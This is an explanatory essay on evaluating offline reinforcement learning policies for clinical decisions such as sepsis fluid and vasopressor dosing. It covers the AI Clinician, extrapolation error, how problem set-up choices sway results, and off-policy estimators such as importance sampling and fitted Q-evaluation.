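# Judging offline reinforcement learning policies for high-stakes use: interpretability, uncertainty and adoption

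## What a policy learned from records leaves its user without

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems that require a series of decisions, where each decision changes the situation the next one has to deal with. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its decision rule, or policy, to raise the total. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of records of past decisions by people or machines, such as hospital charts, to derive a policy that should do better than those decisions, without trying any actions itself. The appeal, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that anyone with a large enough dataset could turn it into such a policy. But the finished policy has not been tried in practice, so a hospital considering it has to judge it from records of other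 people's decisions.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example comes from intensive care. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to computer advice, calls the AI Clinician the most prominent attempt to learn sepsis treatment from past patients. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Besides treating the infection, doctors keep up the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. In septic shock, fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality above 40%. Doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

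In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) looked for that balance in the records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. The field's standard terms fit their design quite directly.

An *episode* is one patient's course, here up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, cut into four-hour steps. The *state* is what is known about the patient at a given step. Komorowski and colleagues took 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, and used a clustering algorithm to sort all the four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group is a state. Two further states, death and discharge, end the episode. The *action* is the treatment over the next four hours. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives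 25 possible actions. The first level is no dose, and the other four for fluid run from 1–50 millilitres to more than 530. The *reward* comes only at the end of the episode and is +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not.

The *behaviour policy* is what the clinicians in the records did in each state, including how often they disagreed. A *Q-value* is the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a particular state and following a stated policy from then on. *Policy value* is the average total reward from following a policy from the start. If survival scores 100 and death scores −100, a policy under which four patients in five survive has a value of 60 before discounting (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). The discount is 1% per step, so survival eighteen steps away counts for about 83 points.

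The policy was then learned in two stages. The first stage used counts from the records to estimate how patients change under treatment. If clinicians had given a certain dose in a certain state forty times, and ten of those patients were in state 300 four hours later, the model sets the probability of that move at one quarter. The probabilities for all states and doses form a table. The second stage, policy iteration, starts from a random policy, uses the table to calculate the Q-value of every action under that policy, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The learned policy names one action for each of the 750 states. The dose shown on the screen is the median of the chosen level.

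Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such models from different samples of the Boston data, kept the one that did best on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They estimated a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the learned one. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the suggested ones, and rose as doses went further above or below them. Under the learned policy, patients would have received less fluid on average, and vasopressors 30% of the time, against 17% in the records. The researchers concluded that the value of the selected treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", and that the advice was individualised and clinically interpretable.

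Imperial College London, where the project was based, gave the public a simpler account. Its article *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (Wighton) quotes one of the researchers saying that the system could "decide the best treatment strategy". The researchers backed away from that claim a few months later. Replying to critics of how they had set up and tested the model, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called it a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device" in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

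### Why the highest estimate is often a thin one

A policy built this way picks, in every state, the action with the highest estimated Q-value. Because the estimates contain errors, this favours actions whose values are overestimated, even when the estimates are right on average. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the expected maximum of several such estimates is at least as large as the maximum of the true values, and the excess grows with the spread of the errors.

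Suppose that all 25 doses in some state are equally good, each with a true value of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that outcomes vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 900 records per dose, the highest of the 25 estimates will average about 0.63, but with six records per dose it will average about 0.92. If a few doses are common and the rest rare, the dose with the highest estimate will usually be a rare one.

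The AI Clinician's training data were thin for the number of choices it had to evaluate. The training set held 13,666 admissions of at most eighteen steps each, or no more than about 246,000 decisions, across 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action. That is at most about 13 decisions per combination on average, and clinicians don't spread their choices evenly. Komorowski and colleagues knew of the danger of sparse data and excluded any transition seen fewer than five times, but that is a low threshold. In their 2019 reply, they added that more than 5% of clinicians had taken the suggested action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, the share was 5% or less. In a state of average size, 5% is about 16 decisions.

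The trouble gets worse when a neural network estimates the Q-values in place of a table, because a network will produce a number for any action, including one that nobody in the records ever took. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. It spreads, because these methods estimate the value of a decision from the values of the decisions that come after it:

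$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $s'$ the next state. If one unfamiliar action in $s'$ has an inflated value, the maximum selects it, which inflates the value of $s$ and then of every state that leads to $s$. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which the learned policy first improved with training and then got sharply worse, while its estimated Q-values became inaccurate. Adding data did not generally prevent this collapse, which makes it different from ordinary overfitting.

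When a program that learns by trial and error overrates an action, it takes the action, gets a worse result than it predicted and lowers its estimate. The more it overrates an action, the sooner it tries it and discovers the error. An offline method cannot test its estimates this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, and offline learning because it cannot verify its extrapolations. In intensive care, correcting an overrated dose by trial and error would mean giving it to patients until enough of them had done badly. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) had data from 78 patients for their study of children on heart-lung support, *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*. They point out that any new strategy would have to be tried on patients whose lives depend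 on current care.

When mistakes do little harm, as when a robot drops an object, further trials can improve a policy learned from records. Levine and colleagues cite a camera-guided robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts. The policy learned from the logs alone worked, but further practice on the real robot improved it considerably.

That difference in the consequences of a mistake partly explains why so much of the literature on judging offline policies is medical. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real problems are offline because experiments are so often unsafe, illegal or costly, and they draw examples from finance and video streaming as well as hospitals. *Batch-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Distribution Network Reconfiguration*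 (2020) finds the same overestimation problem when a policy learns to switch an electricity network from its operators' past choices. Medicine, though, has the shared data. MIMIC-III, the Boston database behind the AI Clinician, is open to outside researchers, and Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, describe how one sepsis cohort from it became one of the field's most influential benchmarks. They also note that there have been few prospective trials, for ethical and practical reasons, so evaluation from records has become the default. The prominence of sepsis in the evidence therefore owes a good deal to which data were available, and doesn't show that sepsis suits the method especially well.

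### What the recommendation leaves out

In another invented example, a state has only two possible doses. Dose A has an estimated Q-value of 0.62 from 6 records, and dose B has 0.60 from 900. With the same standard deviation of 0.4, the rough 95% margin on an average of $n$ outcomes is $1.96 \times 0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which gives 0.32 for A and 0.026 for B. A's true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.30 to 0.94, while B's is almost certainly close to 0.60. If we assume normally distributed errors and know nothing else about the two doses, there is about a 45% chance that B is better.

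The policy's output is "A". It would be the same "A" if both doses had 900 records and A led by 0.2.

This example involves two kinds of uncertainty. The margin of 0.32 is *epistemic*, because it comes from having few records of A and would shrink with more. The standard deviation of 0.4 is *aleatoric*, because patients in the same state on the same dose fare differently, and 900 records measure that variation without reducing it. A doctor who gives B can be nearly sure of its average outcome and still lose the patient. Only the epistemic part is a reason to doubt that the policy chose the right dose. The line between the two depends on how finely the states divide patients, since some of the variation within a state comes from differences that a more detailed description would capture. But finer states hold fewer records each, so splitting a state can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic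 uncertainty. Komorowski and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 states to keep enough records in each.

*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) argues that offline policies are hard to get adopted because they are hard to interpret in the setting where people would use them and lack measures of uncertainty, both for the policy's value and for its individual decisions. The AI Clinician met these three needs unevenly.

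The system did offer a range for the value of its policy. Its developers resampled the test patients 2,000 times, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7 for the learned policy, compared with 54.7 to 58.8 for the clinicians. They had also chosen among their 500 models by the lower end of a 95% interval, to avoid picking one whose estimate was high by chance, and they warned that the interval might be biased. The complaint therefore does not fully apply to this system, though it does apply to any that reports only a point estimate, such as 84.5. Sonabend-W and colleagues call such estimates dangerous because the reader cannot tell whether the sample was large enough to support them.

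*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a policy that suggests one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor for every four-hour block, with no measure of certainty for either. A user can't tell whether a suggestion is backed by hundreds of similar decisions or only a handful. Sonabend-W and colleagues point out that limited evidence for alternatives should be expected wherever medicine has a settled standard of care, because if nearly every doctor follows the guideline, the records contain few departures from it. Where doctors disagree, the records cover several options and can support a comparison. Their method lets the policy depart from usual practice only where the evidence for doing so is strong. Other methods penalize actions with little supporting data during training, an approach known as *pessimism*.

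Finally, the user lacks a reason that makes sense at the bedside. "This action has the highest Q-value" only restates the recommendation. A clinician would want something closer to "the pressure is still low after two litres of fluid, and more fluid has gone badly in patients like this one". Komorowski and colleagues supported their claim that the advice was interpretable by fitting a second model, which ranked the variables by how well they predicted when the policy would give each drug. That ranking describes the policy as a whole, and they conceded in their 2019 reply that it offers no interpretability for an individual patient.

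How much each gap matters depends on who is using the policy. Yin and colleagues treat learning a policy and checking it as separate tasks, and in practice different people often do them. An auditor, such as a hospital committee or a regulator, judges the whole policy and most needs a trustworthy range for its value. A doctor reads one recommendation at a time, and an average over thousands of patients is little help in judging the advice for one of them. An error of 0.3 in a state that one patient in a thousand enters shifts the policy's average by 0.0003, which is far too little for any audit of the average to detect. The doctor treating that patient would need to know that the advice was based on six records.

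## Checking how the decision problem was set up

Those six records depend on choices made before any learning began. Someone decided that the six patients were similar enough to share a state, and that their treatments were similar enough to count as the same dose. Someone also chose how many hours of treatment to add together, what to enter where a chart had a gap, and which outcomes would earn a reward. Different choices would have produced different records, and perhaps a different recommendation. An auditor should examine these choices before looking at any estimate of how good the policy is.

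Researchers often inherit parts of the problem setup from earlier work. Of the 13 sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), ten used only the AI Clinician's four-hour time steps.

### Which patients count as alike

In the AI Clinician, "state 412" means only that, of 750 groups, group 412 has the centre closest to the patient's measurements. It is not a diagnosis or a description doctors would use with each other. A man whose blood pressure is low because his heart is failing could share a group with a woman who has lost a lot of fluid, if enough of their other measurements are similar. The policy would then suggest the same dose of fluid for both, even though a dose that might save her could harm him.

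According to *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), states that mix dissimilar patients bias the learned policy towards inaction. For example, a hypothetical state might contain 100 mildly ill patients and 100 severely ill ones. Doctors withheld a vasopressor from 90 of the mild patients, and 95% of the mild group survive with or without it. They gave it to 90 of the severe patients, who survive 60% of the time with the drug and 40% without. The drug does not lower survival in either group. But overall, 89.5% of untreated patients survive, compared with 63.5% of treated ones, so a policy learned from this state will withhold the drug from everyone in it. The charts recorded how ill each patient was, but the grouping discarded that information. The 2021 study reduced the problem by giving more weight, before grouping, to the variables most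 closely related to treatment and outcome.

Newer systems often replace the groups with a neural network that condenses the patient's history. Sun and Tang's network condenses it into 128 numbers. This can preserve distinctions that 750 groups lose, but a doctor can't interpret the numbers.

The state, which describes the patient, sometimes includes information that partly reveals what the doctor decided to do. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reworked the AI Clinician's data and found that the state variables included the amount of fluid the patient received in each four-hour step. They removed this variable because it was part of the action.

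### What a recommended dose tells the nurse to do

In the usual sepsis set-up, the action is the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor rate during a four-hour step. In Sun and Tang's version, the top vasopressor level starts at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A patient who received 0.50 for ten minutes and 0.10 for the rest of the step gets the same label as one who received 0.50 throughout. If the policy recommends that level, the nurse doesn't know which course to follow.

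The cut-offs also differ between studies. The AI Clinician's highest fluid level begins just above 530 millilitres in four hours, while Sun and Tang's begins at 500 millilitres an hour, or 2,000 in four hours.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, looked at how far the description of a dose affects the policy. Their policies decide whether to give one vasopressor, vasopressin, and how much to give of another, norepinephrine. They described the norepinephrine dose in several ways and recorded how often each resulting policy recommended vasopressin:

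| How the norepinephrine dose is described | Steps with vasopressin | Agreement with clinicians on vasopressin |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual practice | 38.8% | – |
| Any rate up to 0.5 | 77.8% | 52.5% |
| Three levels | 76.8% | 53.1% |
| Ten levels | 92.3% | 42.4% |
| A change of at most 0.1 from the current rate | 12.4% | 65.1% |
| A change of at most 0.2 from the current rate | 97.3% | 38.1% |

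The last two policies differ in how far the norepinephrine rate may move in one step. One recommends vasopressin about an eighth of the time, and the other recommends it nearly always. The action design may not explain the whole gap, because Zou and colleagues also tuned, separately for each design, how heavily to penalize actions with little support in the data. Developers make both choices, and a doctor who sees only "give vasopressin" would not know that either had affected the recommendation. One practical advantage of the designs based on changes is that a nurse can carry out an instruction such as "raise norepinephrine by 0.05".

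A smaller design change can leave most of the policy unchanged. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) compares a policy based on a separate value for each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses with one based on the sum of a value for the fluid dose and a value for the vasopressor dose. Both policies most often recommended less than 500 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor, but they differed notably in key parts of the action space. Comparing how often each policy recommends each action overall can easily miss such disagreements.

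How finely developers divide the doses also affects which combinations of state and action are absent from the data. Sun and Tang cite *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which Gottesman and colleagues wrote with three of the AI Clinician's developers, for the principle that a policy must not extrapolate to such combinations. If developers used only two fluid levels, "some" and "none", almost every state would contain examples of both, and both would look well supported by the data because the categories were so crude. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier critique by Gottesman and colleagues, from 2018, as dealing mainly with how to evaluate a policy.

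### When the reading comes after the dose

Time steps cause a subtler error. For example, one time step runs from 08:00 to 12:00. In the four hours before it, a patient's mean arterial pressure averages 75 millimetres of mercury. The pressure drops to 52 at 09:00, and a nurse starts a vasopressor at 09:10. The pressure is 68 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:30.

Suppose the program takes both the state and the action from this window. The three readings average 65, so the training data gain a patient with a pressure of 65 who received a vasopressor. But two of the three readings were taken after the dose, so they could not have influenced the decision to give it. Before the dose, this patient was much sicker than a pressure of 65 suggests. The program will compare her with untreated patients who really were at 65, which makes the drug look worse than it is. The doctor also cannot use the policy as intended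 at 09:10, because its input is an average that includes a reading from 11:30.

The usual fix is to take the state from the window before the action. In Sun and Tang's setup, the readings in window $k$ form the state $s_k$, the action $a_k$ is the treatment in window $k+1$, and the readings in window $k+1$ help to form the next state. The policy then no longer uses readings taken after the treatment it is choosing. But the drop in pressure that prompted a drug can now look like the drug's result. Our patient's state is now 75, her action is a vasopressor, and her next reading is 65. The data therefore show her pressure falling by 10, although it rose from 52 to 74 after the nurse started the drug.

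Shorter windows don't necessarily help. With one-hour steps, the 09:00 reading and the 09:10 dose are still in the same window, and in the data the pressure falls from 75 to 52 after the drug.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how common this reversal is in the records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the change in insulin rate that followed it fell in the same window, the reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs. It was already common with one-hour windows and became more common with wider ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

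Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial to find out how much harm this does. It used 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A program trained by trial and error stood in for a competent clinician and treated the patients at irregular times, and its decisions became the training records. The researchers trained three offline algorithms on the original records and on versions converted to 10-minute, two-hour or four-hour steps. They then had every learned policy treat the virtual patients.

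All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. This did not show in the estimates made from the records. They were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the original timings, but for policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows they predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

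The 60% figure should not be applied to sepsis. The simulator chose decision times at random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also acknowledge that their simpler environment may have exaggerated the loss. But the reversal requires only that a reading and a response fall within the same window, which must happen constantly in intensive care.

Sun and Tang report that Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient. They also report that Lu and colleagues, in a 2020 sensitivity analysis, found that using one-hour steps significantly altered the policy learned by a deep reinforcement learning method for sepsis.

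Sun and Tang made the most controlled comparison. Using 18,377 intensive care stays, they trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and tested each policy on data cut to each of the four lengths. Survival scored 100 and death 0, so the values can be read roughly as survival percentages. The clinicians scored 94.1. On four-hour test data, the step length used in training made almost no difference, and all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. On one-hour data, the policy trained on four-hour steps scored 97.6 and the one trained on eight-hour steps scored 93.3. When Sun and Tang changed the model of clinicians' behaviour that limits which actions a policy may choose, the order reversed, and the four-hour policy scored 90.6 and the eight-hour policy 96.4.

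Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps with the simpler behaviour model were the most stable. That is a fair reading, but weak grounds for preferring any particular step length. The four one-hour results just given carry as much information as 16 to 50 patients would, out of roughly 2,750 in the test set, and the intervals overlap. The comparison is better evidence that the result depends on the set-up than that any one set-up is right.

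One alternative is to keep the real decision times. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* sets out a way to adapt most existing methods that learn Q-values. The main change is to the discount:

$$Q(s,a) \approx R + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\tau$ is the time until the next decision and $R$ is the reward collected in between. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the value of what follows a four-hour decision is multiplied by $0.99^4$, or about 0.96, while a decision revised after ten minutes leads to almost no discounting. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGym* that a model with fixed steps cannot distinguish the effects of the same dose over different durations. Frost and colleagues used the adapted method in their trial, but of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that they reviewed, 43 converted their data to regular steps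 and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

### Gaps in the chart

A fixed time step also creates gaps, because hospitals don't measure everything every hour. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) compared seven methods of estimating missing vital signs. The chosen method had a loss of 154 for mean arterial pressure. If that is a squared error, as is usual, the estimates were typically off by about 12 millimetres of mercury. In septic shock, doctors commonly aim for a pressure of at least 65, so an error of 12 can change whether a patient appears to need a vasopressor. Unless the developers mark the estimates, they can't be distinguished from measurements later. Drawing a line between the readings on either side of a gap also brings back the look-ahead error, since the later reading may reflect treatment given in the meantime.

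Luo and colleagues found that the original data included patients whose records broke off and resumed later, with the steps on either side of the gap treated as consecutive. They dropped these patients, which removed the false transitions. However, the remaining patients may have been watched more closely than those the policy will be used for.

The same database can yield quite different populations. Mortality was 14.5% among Yu and Huang's sepsis patients and 5.9% among Sun and Tang's, although both groups came from MIMIC-III. The two teams selected patients and defined outcomes differently. Sun and Tang also kept only stays long enough to appear at every step length, and they warn that this may have introduced selection bias.

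### What the score rewards

Before discounting, a Q-value of 60 means a 60% chance of survival on Sun and Tang's scale but an 80% chance on the AI Clinician's, where death scores −100. A doctor might reasonably read it as 60% in both cases. Discounting changes the number again. If survival is certain but 80 hours away, a discount of 1% per step reduces its value to about 82 points with four-hour steps and 45 with one-hour steps. The Q-value is also calculated on the assumption that everyone will follow the policy from then on. That assumption fails if a doctor accepts one suggestion and then goes back to her own judgement.

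Even this conversion fails once the reward includes anything besides survival. In one of their experiments, Zou and colleagues gave +10 for survival and −10 for death, and subtracted a small amount for each step of vasopressor use. The penalty for vasopressin was 0.1 per step, so before discounting, 200 steps of it lower the total reward by 20, the same as the difference between survival and death. The reward formula sets this trade-off between vasopressin use and death whether or not any doctor has agreed to it.

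Survival also has no single obvious definition. Luo and colleagues replaced the AI Clinician's 90-day outcome with death in hospital, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. Under their definition, a patient who goes home and dies in the sixth week counts as a survivor, though the 90-day outcome would count that patient as a death.

Other researchers reward short-term improvement. Yu and Huang built seven reward formulas from changes in organ-failure scores, blood pressure and laboratory results, and used an algorithm to infer the weights from clinicians' behavior. They note that the standard indicators don't necessarily track mortality. In the 2021 sepsis study, a reward for correcting the immediate disturbance in circulation produced a policy closer to what clinicians did than a reward for survival did. That could make the policy's advice easier for a doctor to recognize, but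 it isn't evidence that more patients would live.

Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data, varying the reward and the evaluation method, among other things. The ranking of the algorithms shifted considerably, and in some cases a policy that chose doses at random beat the learned ones. The evaluation methods account for part of this, so the results don't show that the learned policies were useless. But a developer who reports one win under one reward gives an auditor very little evidence that the policy is better.

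### Rebuilding the policy

None of these errors shows up in an ordinary confidence interval. Let $V$ be the policy's true value on real patients, $V_m$ its value in the world as the set-up describes it, and $\hat V$ the estimate from the records. Then

$$\hat V - V = (\hat V - V_m) + (V_m - V)$$

An interval describes the first bracket, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. The second bracket is the error from the set-up, which adding patients does not change. If the data wrongly show a vasopressor lowering the blood pressure of our 09:10 patient, every new sample drawn from those data can include the same error. Adding a million patients whose data were prepared the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Testing on another hospital's charts doesn't help either if they are prepared the same way.

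In their second experiment, Zou and colleagues used a more detailed reward, taken from a study of when to start vasopressin, and trained every policy without a penalty for poorly supported actions. When norepinephrine could take any rate, the estimated gain over clinicians was 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 14.2. When it was limited to ten levels, the estimated gain was 29.5 points, with an interval from 20.1 to 38.3. The second policy may really be better, but someone shown only the first interval would not have known that describing the dose differently could move the estimate so far outside it.

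Developers can check the set-up by changing it and training again. Before anyone sees the results, doctors and developers agree on a list of set-ups they could defend. They might allow two ways of handling time, two descriptions of the state, two definitions of survival and two treatments of missing values, which gives 16 combinations. One combination produces the policy being judged, and the other 15 produce alternatives to compare it with. The list excludes any set-up whose state includes readings taken after the dose, because such a set-up is wrong.

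The developers then train a policy under each combination and apply all the policies to the same real decisions from held-out charts. They need a common scale to compare doses. Sun and Tang converted a four-hour action into one-hour steps by repeating it. To convert a one-hour action into a four-hour one, they repeated it, added up the fluid and took the highest vasopressor level. For each decision, the auditor counts how many of the 15 alternative policies recommend a different action.

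Suppose the policy recommends starting a vasopressor, but six of the 15 policies trained on alternative set-ups don't. Some of this disagreement could come from chance in training, so the developers also retrain the original policy 15 times, changing only the random starting point. If only one of those runs changes the recommendation, most of the disagreement comes from the set-up. The doctor then knows that the advice depends on choices about which reasonable people differ.

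If most patients need little fluid and no vasopressor, policies trained under different set-ups will agree on most decisions, and an average over all decisions can hide their differences. The auditor should separately count the decisions where the policy departs from usual practice, because those are the ones that adoption would change.

Agreement between alternative set-ups can also be misleading. If all 15 use fixed time windows, they could all reverse cause and effect in the same way, so at least one should keep the actual decision times. All 15 also lack any information missing from the charts. If six of them disagree with the advice, that does not mean it has a 40% chance of being wrong, because people chose the set-ups rather than drawing them at random. Frost and colleagues could measure the error directly because they could test the policies in a simulator. With hospital records alone,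 comparing set-ups can reveal advice that depends on the set-up, but it cannot show that the remaining advice is correct.

### What to get in writing

An auditor should have written answers to these questions before considering any estimate of the policy's value:

- At what moment does each recommendation apply, and had every reading behind it reached the chart by then?
- Which patients did the developers leave out, and how did their mortality compare with that of the patients who stayed in?
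- When doctors read a sample of charts from the same state, do they agree that those patients should get the same treatment?
- What exactly should a nurse do on seeing each action, at what rate and for how long?
- Which values did the program estimate, did it use later readings to do so, and can the user tell them from measurements?
- How much drug use, or how large a change in a laboratory result, does the reward treat as equal to one death, and which doctors accepted that?
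- Under which other set-ups did the developers rebuild the policy, when did they settle the list, and how often did the advice change where it departs from usual practice?

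## Estimating the policy's value from past records

An auditor who accepts the set-up still has to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has used. *Off-policy evaluation* uses charts showing how patients fared under their doctors' decisions to estimate how such patients would have fared under the policy. Some methods use the records of patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Others predict the results of treatments that the patients never got.

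All of these estimators require that doctors sometimes took the recommended actions in every state the policy would lead to. They also require the state to include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If it doesn't, there is unmeasured confounding, which no estimator can remove.

### Reweighting the patients who matched

*Importance sampling* counts some patients more than others, so that the records look as if the policy had produced them. If doctors gave the recommended dose to a quarter of the patients in some state, each patient who got it counts four times, standing in for three who didn't. Over a whole stay, these factors multiply:

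$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iG_i$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the learned policy takes the action patient $i$ received at step $t$, $\pi_b$ is the probability that clinicians take it, and $G_i$ is the patient's total discounted reward. If $\pi_b$ is correct, the estimate converges to the policy's true value as the number of patients grows.

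Importance sampling may need an enormous number of episodes. A policy like the AI Clinician's names one action per state, so the probability $\pi$ it gives any action is either 1 or 0. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that a patient whose doctors departed from such a policy even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose clinicians chose the recommended action half the time at each of 10 steps. The chance that a patient's whole treatment matches is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 episodes would match, each with a weight of 1,024. If 13 patients happen to match and all of them survive, with survival scoring 100, the estimate is 13 × 1,024 × 100 / 10,000, or 133, even though no policy can score more than 100.

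*Weighted importance sampling* avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the example, this estimate is the plain average of the matching patients' outcomes, so it can't fall outside the range of possible outcomes. However, it has some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. With only ten matching patients, one more or one fewer death still moves the estimate by 20 points. Komorowski and colleagues used this estimator for the AI Clinician.

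Nobody knows $\pi_b$ for human clinicians, so developers estimate it, and small errors multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.50 at each of ten steps and the estimate is 0.45, the weight comes out 2.9 times too large. Rare actions cause more trouble because the formula divides by a probability close to zero. As one remedy, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes a 5% chance of a random action into the estimated behaviour policy. With 25 possible actions, this keeps every probability from falling below 0.002 and any single factor from exceeding 500.

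When rewards arrive along the way, *per-decision* versions weight each reward only by the actions that came before it. If treatment departs from the policy on Wednesday, Tuesday's reward still counts. This would help with a diabetes policy that earns a reward whenever glucose is in range, but not with a sepsis policy whose only reward is survival at the end. The weights also depend on the length of the stay. In our example, a patient whose treatment matched the policy for three steps before they went home has a weight of 8, while one whose treatment matched for ten steps has a weight of 1,024. Sun and Tang therefore normalised the weights separately at each step, over the patients still in the data at that point.

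### How many patients the estimate rests on

The *effective sample size* measures how far a few patients dominate a weighted average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 give $(8+1+1)^2/(8^2+1^2+1^2) = 100/66$, or about 1.5, so they provide little more information than one patient.

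Results in real studies can be even worse. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a language-model policy for treating sepsis on 500 held-out patients. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient supplied two-thirds of the total weight, even after the factor for each step was capped at 20, which affected 47% of the steps. A policy that chose doses at random had an effective sample size of 1.0. Random doses match every patient to some degree, but the weight concentrates on whoever received a run of unusual treatments.

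The effective sample size can also collapse when patients have few decision points. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examines drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, with two decision points per patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. The effective sample size was only 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. Rhee traces the collapse to one treatment that doctors had prescribed 2.5% of the time. A policy that recommends this treatment multiplies the weight of each patient who received it by about 40.

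### Predicting the untried treatment

*Fitted Q-evaluation*, or FQE, learns from single decisions and doesn't need a whole stay to match. It starts with a rough estimate $\hat Q$, such as the immediate reward. For every decision in the records, it then calculates a target:

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

The program fits a new $\hat Q$ to these targets and repeats the process, typically until the values stop changing. The policy's value is the average of $\hat Q$ over the patients' first states, for the actions the policy would take there. The formula is similar to the one used for learning, but it uses the value of the action the fixed policy would take instead of the highest value of any action, which removes one source of overestimation.

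Suppose that after dose A, 70% of patients in some state stabilise and 30% get worse. The policy would then give B to the stable patients and C to the others. Past patients scored 80 on average if they got B when stable, and 10 if they got C when worse. FQE values A at 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, even if no patient ever received A and then B. In the ten-step example, about 50,000 of the 100,000 decisions in the 10,000 episodes match the policy, but importance sampling could use only the ten or so patients whose decisions matched throughout.

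Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) assumes that a patient who became stable after treatment A will respond to treatment B like any other stable patient. This assumption fails if the state groups dissimilar patients together. FQE also needs a model flexible enough to represent the true values, and it is as prone to extrapolation error as the learning methods.

Developers sometimes skip this step and report the Q-values from training, which are worse estimates of the policy's value. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the policy's advantage over doctors was 5 to 131 times as large when calculated from these Q-values as when estimated with FQE. Part of that range probably comes from dividing by FQE advantages close to zero. Rhee also cites an earlier comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which FQE ranked policies with a correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for the training Q-values.

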